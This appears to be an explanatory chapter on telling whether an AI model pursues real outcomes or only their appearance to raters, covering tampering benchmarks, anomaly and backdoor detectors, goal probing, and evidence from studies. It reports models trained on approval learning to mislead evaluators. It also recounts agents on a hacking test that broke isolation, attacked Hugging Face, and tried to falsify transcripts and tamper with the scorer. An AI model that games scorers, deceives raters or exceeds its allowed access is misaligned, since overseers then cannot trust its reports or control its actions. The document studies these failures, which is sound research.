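Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested simpler methods in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four datasets in which several yes-or-no measurements stand in for a fact. The measurements always match the fact in the trusted part of each dataset, but in the untrusted part they are sometimes all "yes" when the truth is "no". They call such a case a fake positive, and a case where the "yes" is true a real positive. They first trained a small language model to predict the measurements. Each technique then had to separate real positives from fake ones without any correct labels for the untrusted part.

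| Dataset | Fact to be established | Measurements | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Whether a short program leaves the "diamond" in a list | Three properties the program prints | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | Whether an AI in a story really meets its profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks | Better than the baselines, but far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | Whether the edited text has three properties | Better than the baselines, but well short of a probe trained on the true answers |
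| Programs | Whether a program is correct | Whether it passes each of its test cases | No better than the simplest baselines |

For the vault, the paper contradicts itself on whether the best techniques came close to a probe trained on the true answers. For the stories, Roger and colleagues measured how often a method scores a random real positive above a random fake one; guessing would give 50%. Probes fitted only to the trusted stories, where the state and its appearance agree, came out well below 50%, so they tended to score fakes above real positives when the two differed.

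The technique that worked best on the stories and the text properties relies on measurements that contradict each other. When they do, at least one is wrong, but the technique doesn't require knowing which. The researchers trained a probe to tell these cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases in which every measurement was positive. For the medication assistant, the measurements could be the rater's verdict, a message from the user the next day and a pharmacy record. A probe trained on chats where these conflict might learn to recognise misleading chats from the network's internal state, but it would miss errors that have nothing in common with the visible conflicts.

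Another technique, probing after concept erasure, removes the appearance direction first and then trains on the trusted cases. The invented layer from the discussion of truth probes shows why this can work. That layer stores the truth *t* along direction *u* with strength 1, and the rater's judgement *g* along *v* with strength 2:

$$h = t\,u + 2g\,v.$$

Suppose that a fifth of the untrusted positives are fake, as in the vault dataset, and that every negative is genuine. The average activity over positives minus the average over negatives then points along 2*u* + 5*v*. Removing that direction leaves only 5*u* − 2*v*, which gives each case a score of

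$$5t - 4g.$$

A real positive scores +1, a real negative −1 and a fake positive −9. A probe trained only on the trusted cases learns that higher scores indicate positives, so it rejects the fakes. The ordinary difference-in-means probe, trained on the same cases, would accept them.

The fakes make this possible even though nobody knows which cases they are. If the untrusted set contained none, the direction removed would be *u* + 2*v*, and the remaining score would be 2*t* − 2*g*, which is zero for every trusted case, so the probe would learn nothing from it. With few fakes, the difference in score between trusted positives and trusted negatives is tiny, and noise could easily hide it. This fits Roger and colleagues' results on the vault dataset, where erasure beat their other probes when fakes were common relative to real positives. Delayed overdoses are rare, so developers would need to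 collect chats in which they are over-represented.

In the benchmark's stories and text properties, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the answers treated as true, so those answers are also GPT-4's judgements. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, in which nothing had adapted to avoid detection, and they expected their simple techniques to fail in some important cases.

### Noticing when Bob is answering

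EleutherAI, a research group, tested anomaly detection on the quirky models, which answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". The detectors were fitted only on Alice's easy questions and had to flag Bob's hard ones. In 2023 their average score was 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by identifying which name was in the prompt.

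Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder by using 16 names for characters like Alice and 16 for characters like Bob. No name from the detector's training data appeared in its test. One of their simplest detectors takes the average activity *μ* on trusted prompts and a matrix *Σ* that records how the activity usually varies, and measures how far new activity *h* is from normal:

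$$\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

A departure counts for more in a direction where trusted activity hardly varies. Other detectors measured how parts of the network affected the answer, or also used the unlabelled test prompts to find directions in which they varied more than trusted ones. The results depended heavily on the model and the questions. These are the best scores for three kinds of question, picked from many detectors after the fact:

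| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Product reviews | 0.760 | 0.741 |

On some other questions, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. That does not explain the poor results on populations or reviews. The reviews, which Bob judges by their positive words, are the closest to the medication example. Averaged over all the detectors, the scores on reviews were 0.488 for Mistral and 0.528 for Llama, about what guessing would give.

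A detector on Mistral that used the unlabelled test prompts had the best average across all kinds of question, 0.936. It scored 0.964 on questions where Alice and Bob give different answers and 0.926 where they give the same answer. So it detected Bob's way of answering even when his answer was right. This could help developers find an assistant that has begun to predict raters' verdicts, before the verdicts go wrong. But for the same reason, an alarm is only weak evidence that a particular answer is false.

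A score of 0.936 is less reassuring when errors are rare. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 chats, raters misjudged 80 grateful users. Suppose a detector is this good at picking out those 80, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width for both groups. If developers set the threshold to flag only 1% of the other chats, the detector would catch about 34 of the 80 and raise 99 false alarms. That would be useful for choosing whom to phone, but a poor safeguard if one missed case could be catastrophic. Johnston and colleagues think these methods may be adequate where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and better tests.

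### Comparing how answers respond to small changes

A newer method, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), uses a network's weights rather than its activity. It makes many small random changes to the weights and records how strongly each altered network still supports the original answers. If a new answer and the trusted answers depend on the same mechanism, their scores should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that a different mechanism produced the new answer.

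They tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. On language models, the method scored at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, on the same scale as EleutherAI's results. It also worked on models trained to disguise their internal activity, where methods based on that activity failed. On image classifiers, it averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of backdoor defence, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

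A backdoor is easier to isolate than a habit of following the rater's judgement. Keenan and colleagues argue that their method works because a hidden mechanism has to use weights that can change without affecting normal behaviour, or ordinary testing would expose it. But that habit also operates in ordinary chats, where it gives the right answers. Changing the weights behind it would affect both those chats and the grateful overdose case, so their scores would rise and fall together, and the method would classify the overdose case as normal.

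## Why does the difference matter most when a model's goals are read?

Raters may rarely be wrong, which limits the damage when developers misread a model's beliefs. Suppose developers use a probe labelled "user unharmed" to decide which users to phone, but the probe actually tracks the rater's judgement. They will fail to phone the 80 grateful users in 10,000 whom the raters misjudged, but using the probe this way doesn't add to their number. A goal can make such cases more common, because the model acts on it. A model that looks for the best way to make the user *appear* unharmed may find or create the rare situations in which the user only appears so.

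### Choosing among 100,100 plans

Suppose a system can choose among 100,100 plans. Of these, 100,000 keep the user safe, and the rater would give each of them at most 9 out of 10. The other 100 only seem to keep the user safe, and the rater would give each of them a 10. The false plans could plausibly get the better rating because real safety often has a drawback the rater can see, such as the awkward question about what is in the flu patient's painkiller.

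$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{100{,}000}{100{,}100} \approx 99.9\%, \qquad P(\text{safe} \mid \text{rating} = 10) = 0$$

If the rater believes that all these plans are safe, a developer who checks the rater's belief on randomly chosen plans will find one mistake in a thousand. But a system that picks the top-rated plan will pick an unsafe one every time.

A system that aims at safety itself can also go wrong this way, because choosing the plan it estimates to be safest tends to favor plans whose safety it overestimates. But learning more about medicine would reduce those mistakes, while an approval-seeking system that learns more about the rater only gets better at finding the 100 false plans.

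These numbers are an extreme case. Rating scales have a top, so some safe plans might also get a 10. If 1,000 of them do, and the system picks at random among the top-rated plans, it picks a safe one 91% of the time (1,000 out of 1,100). If only 100 do, it picks a safe one 50% of the time. A coarse scale therefore offers some protection, as long as nothing else breaks the tie.

If a safe plan and a false plan both get a rating of 10, the effort each takes could break the tie. Suppose the system subtracts points for effort. If the safe plan loses 3 points and the false one loses 1, the false plan wins by 9 to 7. But deception can also take more effort. A false plan that gets a 10 and loses 4 points is beaten by a safe plan that gets a 9 and loses 2. Making a convincing fake diamond may well be harder than stopping the thief, whereas the medication assistant only has to leave out a question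 to deceive the user.

The system may also be unable to consider every plan. Suppose it draws some plans at random and picks the one with the highest rating.

| Plans considered | Chance that the chosen plan is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

A weak search is fairly safe here even with the wrong goal. But developers might test the system while its search is weak and then give it more computing time, which would make its behaviour much worse without changing its goal. A weak search is also less safe if the plans don't come up at random. If earlier training on ratings has made one in ten of the system's ideas a false plan, the system will make an unsafe choice 65% of the time when it considers ten ideas.

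### Pointing a search at a concept

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment theorist John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures from different possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, there is a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. He would much prefer a world without it, but he doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks the two worlds about equally. Another world's pictures include a news broadcast about mass graves, and he ranks that world low. The AI could conclude that he dislikes news reports of mass graves. A search for the worlds he would rank highest would then favour those in which killings go unreported.

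People could rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. Wentworth thinks this would work only for people who could foresee what each action would do. Real people can't, and some actions involve ideas they don't have, just as a premodern thinker had no concept of genetic engineering.

He traces the problem to people valuing things they infer and never directly sense. They want strangers to *be* happy, even strangers they will never meet, and believing it isn't enough. Some of what they value may not even exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. If an AI plans with a person's picture of the world, it will make that person's mistakes. If it plans with its own, the thing the person values may have no counterpart in that picture. This is the same ontology mismatch as in the SmartVault.

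In another post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes setting a model's goal by hand. Developers would find the model's internal concept of what they want and the process the model uses to search for plans, then make that concept the target of the search. This assumes that models form many of the same concepts as people and contain a general search process that can take different targets. If both assumptions hold, training no longer has to produce the right goal. Wentworth expects developers would have to build the target from the model's concepts, since a ready-made one probably won't exist, and reset it repeatedly during training.

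The proposal depends on choosing the right concept. Suppose the developers choose a feature that matches whether the user is safe on 99.9% of random plans, but it is the concept of appearing safe. The system they deliberately build around it will pick one of the 100 false plans, despite excellent test results. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because aiming one at "not-quite-the-right-target" would be irreversible.

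Developers who read a model's goal without setting it face the same danger. If they mistake an approval goal for a health goal, they may release the model and give it more freedom. The opposite mistake is less harmful, since it mostly leads to unnecessary retraining.

Some commenters doubt that models search in the way the post assumes. One argues that a model can't compare an astronomical number of plans. It may consider ten, or a million, and then the most important factor is which plans it considers. Another gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which relies on shortcuts that work only for winning and would be useless if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance to a point, which ignores the walls, is a useful guide to reaching it,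 whichever point is the goal.

The medication assistant could have shortcuts of both kinds. Knowing that two products share an ingredient helps it protect the user and predict a rating, while a habit of avoiding alarming subjects helps only with the rating. If developers changed the assistant's target to the user's health, it might still rarely come up with a reply that asks about the painkiller.

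### Why both features are active under either goal

A system has to represent how things currently stand as well as its goal, so developers can't assume that whichever feature is active while the assistant composes a reply represents the goal. One of Chalmers's examples is a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a target of 70.

Whether the assistant aims at approval or at the user's health, it has reasons to track both approval and harm. If it aims at approval, avoiding harm is usually the easiest way to get it, because a user who collapses during the chat will lead to a bad rating. The assistant will therefore keep careful track of drugs, doses and interactions. If it aims at the user's health, the raters' likely opinion is evidence about harm, because they may know something it doesn't. Developers may also block a reply that raters dislike, or train the assistant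 to stop giving replies like it, and that could leave later users worse off.

The two goals arrange the same estimates differently:

$$\text{approval goal:}\quad \text{harm estimate} \to \text{predicted rating} \to \text{reply}$$

$$\text{health goal:}\quad \text{predicted rating} \to \text{harm estimate} \to \text{reply}$$

An investigator would find both features active in either assistant. Deleting the harm feature would make both assistants give worse advice, and even changing the predicted rating could alter what both write.

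### Changing one estimate while holding the other

An experiment can tell the two arrangements apart by changing one estimate, keeping the other from following it, and watching which reply the assistant chooses. Suppose that for each possible reply *r*, the assistant estimates the chance *u(r)* that the user stays unharmed and the chance *j(r)* that the rater approves. It then picks the reply with the highest score

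$$S(r) = a\,u(r) + c\,j(r).$$

A pure health goal has *c* = 0, and a pure approval goal has *a* = 0.

If the investigator raises *u* and lets everything else respond, the predicted rating will usually rise too. If it rises by *k* for every unit of *u*, the score rises by *a + ck* per unit. With *a* = 0, *c* = 1 and *k* = 0.8, the score rises by 0.8, so an assistant that aims only at approval would appear to aim at the user's health. To prevent this, the investigator records the activity that carries the predicted rating, changes the harm estimate, and restores the recorded activity before the network chooses a reply. The reverse experiment changes the predicted rating and holds the harm estimate fixed.

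| What the choice depends on | Harm estimate changes, predicted rating follows | Harm estimate changes, predicted rating held | Predicted rating changes, harm estimate held |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's health | Choice shifts | Choice shifts | No shift |
| Approval | Choice shifts | No shift | Choice shifts |
| Both | Choice shifts | Choice shifts | Choice shifts |
| Habits that use neither estimate | No shift | No shift | No shift |

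Suppose an assistant aims at the user's health and expects developers to block an unpopular reply. A lower predicted rating then makes the reply less useful to the user. The investigator should therefore hold the final harm estimate fixed, since it already takes the blocking into account. If an earlier estimate were held fixed instead, the assistant would look as if it wanted approval for its own sake.

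The experiment also has to measure how far the choice shifts, because a correct reply doesn't show that approval carries no weight. Take the user with flu, and suppose the assistant makes these estimates:

| Reply | Chance the user stays unharmed | Chance the rater approves |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what is in the painkiller | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Say good night | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The assistant asks about the painkiller whenever 0.89*a* is greater than 0.35*c*, so it gives the right reply even if its goal gives approval two and a half times as much weight as health. If the harm were less certain or the rater harder to please, the same goal could lead it to say good night instead.

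All this requires first finding *u* and *j* in the network and separating them with the tests already described. It also assumes that the network has both kinds of estimate for each reply. A network may instead have only habits, such as changing the subject when a chat turns gloomy. It could then behave just like an approval-seeker without any internal state that represents approval as a goal.

### What training on approval did to two small models

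Most of the evidence on what models pursue comes from their behaviour. An early study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used two models that were small even then. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program.

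The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. The reward for one came from a model of how people had judged similar arguments, and the reward for the other came from a model of people's general preferences between chatbot replies. The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong overall, and how often they accepted a wrong output, before and after this training.

| Task and reward | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
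|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while correctness barely improved. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing at random. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they hadn't become lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, correctness improved, and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the flawed reward seems to have caused most of the problem.

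We would expect this from models that aim at approval, but it doesn't show that these models had that aim. The programming model never received human ratings during training. It got a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this reward because their evaluators tended to write a few simple tests themselves. Perhaps the model aimed at passing simple tests, and this happened to fool people. Or perhaps it had no such aim. Training strengthens whatever came before a reward, and that might include tangled code with few helper functions, a style a model can pick up without estimating what a reader would think. Such code is hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests.

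Wen and colleagues also tried a probe for detecting deception. In earlier work, it had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. On the new models, it did little better than chance. The models may have had no deceptive intention, or this may have been the wrong probe to detect it.

### Agents that tried to pass a check that didn't exist

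In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined their messages, actions and written reasoning.

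Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw didn't give access to the flag. Within hours, agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, gives the time as four hours in a summary with the same title. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts for use of the specified flaw. OpenAI had set up no such check, and agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to swap the target programs, falsify their transcripts or tamper with the scorer. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal solutions.

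This case naturally separates the state, that the agent broke in through the specified flaw, from the appearance, that the scorer will find that it did. On an impossible task, the agent can't bring about the state, so its efforts can only affect the appearance. The agents also held flags, the only thing that would have earned them a pass, but didn't submit them because they expected the scorer to reject them. Their choices followed a mistaken prediction of the scorer's verdict, which is much better evidence that they were using an appearance concept than confusing code is.

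This still doesn't settle what the agents were aiming at. An agent might prefer a real solution and fake one only when the task is impossible. That would fit the message board's first hours, when most messages were about finding valid solutions. A desire for a high score doesn't explain everything either. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. Recruiters for these experiments sometimes argued that a volunteer had no score left to lose, because it had already seen its flag and the scorer would disqualify it. But one researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain their willingness to help.

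Researchers could run a better test by giving the same agents tasks that can be either solved honestly or faked convincingly, and varying how much work each takes. Agents that prefer solving the task to faking it should accept some extra work to do so. Researchers could also tell the agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag, and see whether they still try to solve the task as instructed.

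METR had the agents' reasoning, which most behavioural studies lack, but it was spread over more than a thousand very long transcripts. Its researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable and which sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to investigate which "motives" lie behind such incidents and how they arise from training and deployment.

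Friedl and colleagues proved that even perfect feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, so rewarding only good behaviour doesn't avoid the problem either.

### The case for the state concept as the goal

There are good reasons to expect training to produce a health goal more often than these examples suggest. A network probably learns about harm in pretraining, before anyone rates its replies. When training on ratings begins, an assistant that based its replies on this concept would already earn nearly all the reward, because the raters are usually right. Only 80 chats in 10,000 would then push it towards the raters' mistakes.

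Harm may also be the more natural concept to learn. *The Pointers Problem* mostly stresses how hard it is to match one mind's concepts to another's, but it makes an exception for concepts like "tree". Even an alien with a completely different picture of the world could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tells you about the others. Injury seems to be a similar pattern, since it helps predict enzyme levels, ambulance calls and missed work, while the judgments of one company's raters predict little besides ratings.

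False plans may also be too rare for training to reward. In the example with 100,100 plans, a system that tries plans at random tries a false one about once in a thousand attempts. By then it may have settled on protecting the user. Wen and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence against this, because their evaluators made mistakes in 31% to 43% of cases even before the training, and few developers would knowingly use such poor raters for medical advice.

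However, a modern assistant also writes code, summarises documents and solves equations. A healthy user, a working program and an accurate summary have little in common except that raters or automatic scorers approve of them. A single goal of getting approval could therefore cover tasks that would otherwise need many separate goals about the outcomes themselves. This isn't decisive, because a goal of doing what the user really wants would also cover every task. False plans, which only appear to achieve the outcome, may also stop being rare, since a system will find more of them as training improves its search. Each one that earns a high rating strengthens whatever produced it, so a goal that began as the user's health could gradually shift towards approval.

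Whether a model acquires a goal about a state or about its appearance probably depends on how often training rewards the appearance without the state. A medication assistant trained with careful raters and occasional follow-up calls seems more likely to acquire a goal about the state itself, in this case health, than a coding agent that can try thousands of ways to satisfy an automatic scorer.

### Reading preferences from a model's activity

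Researchers have begun to look for preferences inside networks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They gave each model pairs of tasks and let it choose which to do. From many choices among 6,000 tasks, they calculated how strongly each model preferred each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict these preferences from the model's activity as it finished reading a task.

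The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the models' actual preferences at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers could also change Gemma's choice between two tasks by pushing the activity for one task along the probe's direction and the activity for the other the opposite way. The chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task they favoured. The same method didn't control Qwen's choices.

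The probe's scores also changed when a model's preferences changed. Under Gemma's usual assistant persona, the probe scored harmful exchanges 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same topics. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored harmful exchanges 1.15 points above harmless ones. A similar probe on a separate network that only encodes text did not reverse its ranking, so the wording of the exchanges probably doesn't explain the change.

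These results can't show whether a model prefers an outcome or the appearance of it. The data included a harmful request and its harmless counterpart only if at least two of three AI judges agreed on how to classify them, and included true and false statements only if both models reliably classified them correctly. These filters are a sensible way to get clean data, but they also remove the cases in which a judge is fooled. Without those cases, a model that prefers whatever its evaluators would approve of could produce the same scores as one that prefers harmless tasks.

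The probe also measures only how much a model prefers something, which corresponds to the total *S* in the formula above. It doesn't divide that total into parts for health and approval. Gilg and colleagues claim only that such a direction exists, and they report that several unrelated directions also predict the preferences. A stronger preference doesn't mean better behaviour, either. Pushing Gemma's activity far enough along the direction raised the share of harmful requests it carried out from 0% to 65%.

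A probe for *S* could still make the experiment on the two estimates easier, because it can detect a shift in preference that is too small to change the reply. Gilg and colleagues also used a suitable design, in which they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a certain subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task on that subject had the largest change in score among 50 tasks. An investigator could similarly apply the change-of-rater test to a medical chat and compare the scores for asking about the painkiller and for saying good night. If the score for saying good night falls relative to the score for asking when a pharmacist replaces the lay rater, the assistant's preference depends at least partly on the predicted verdict. This test needs the same precautions as before.
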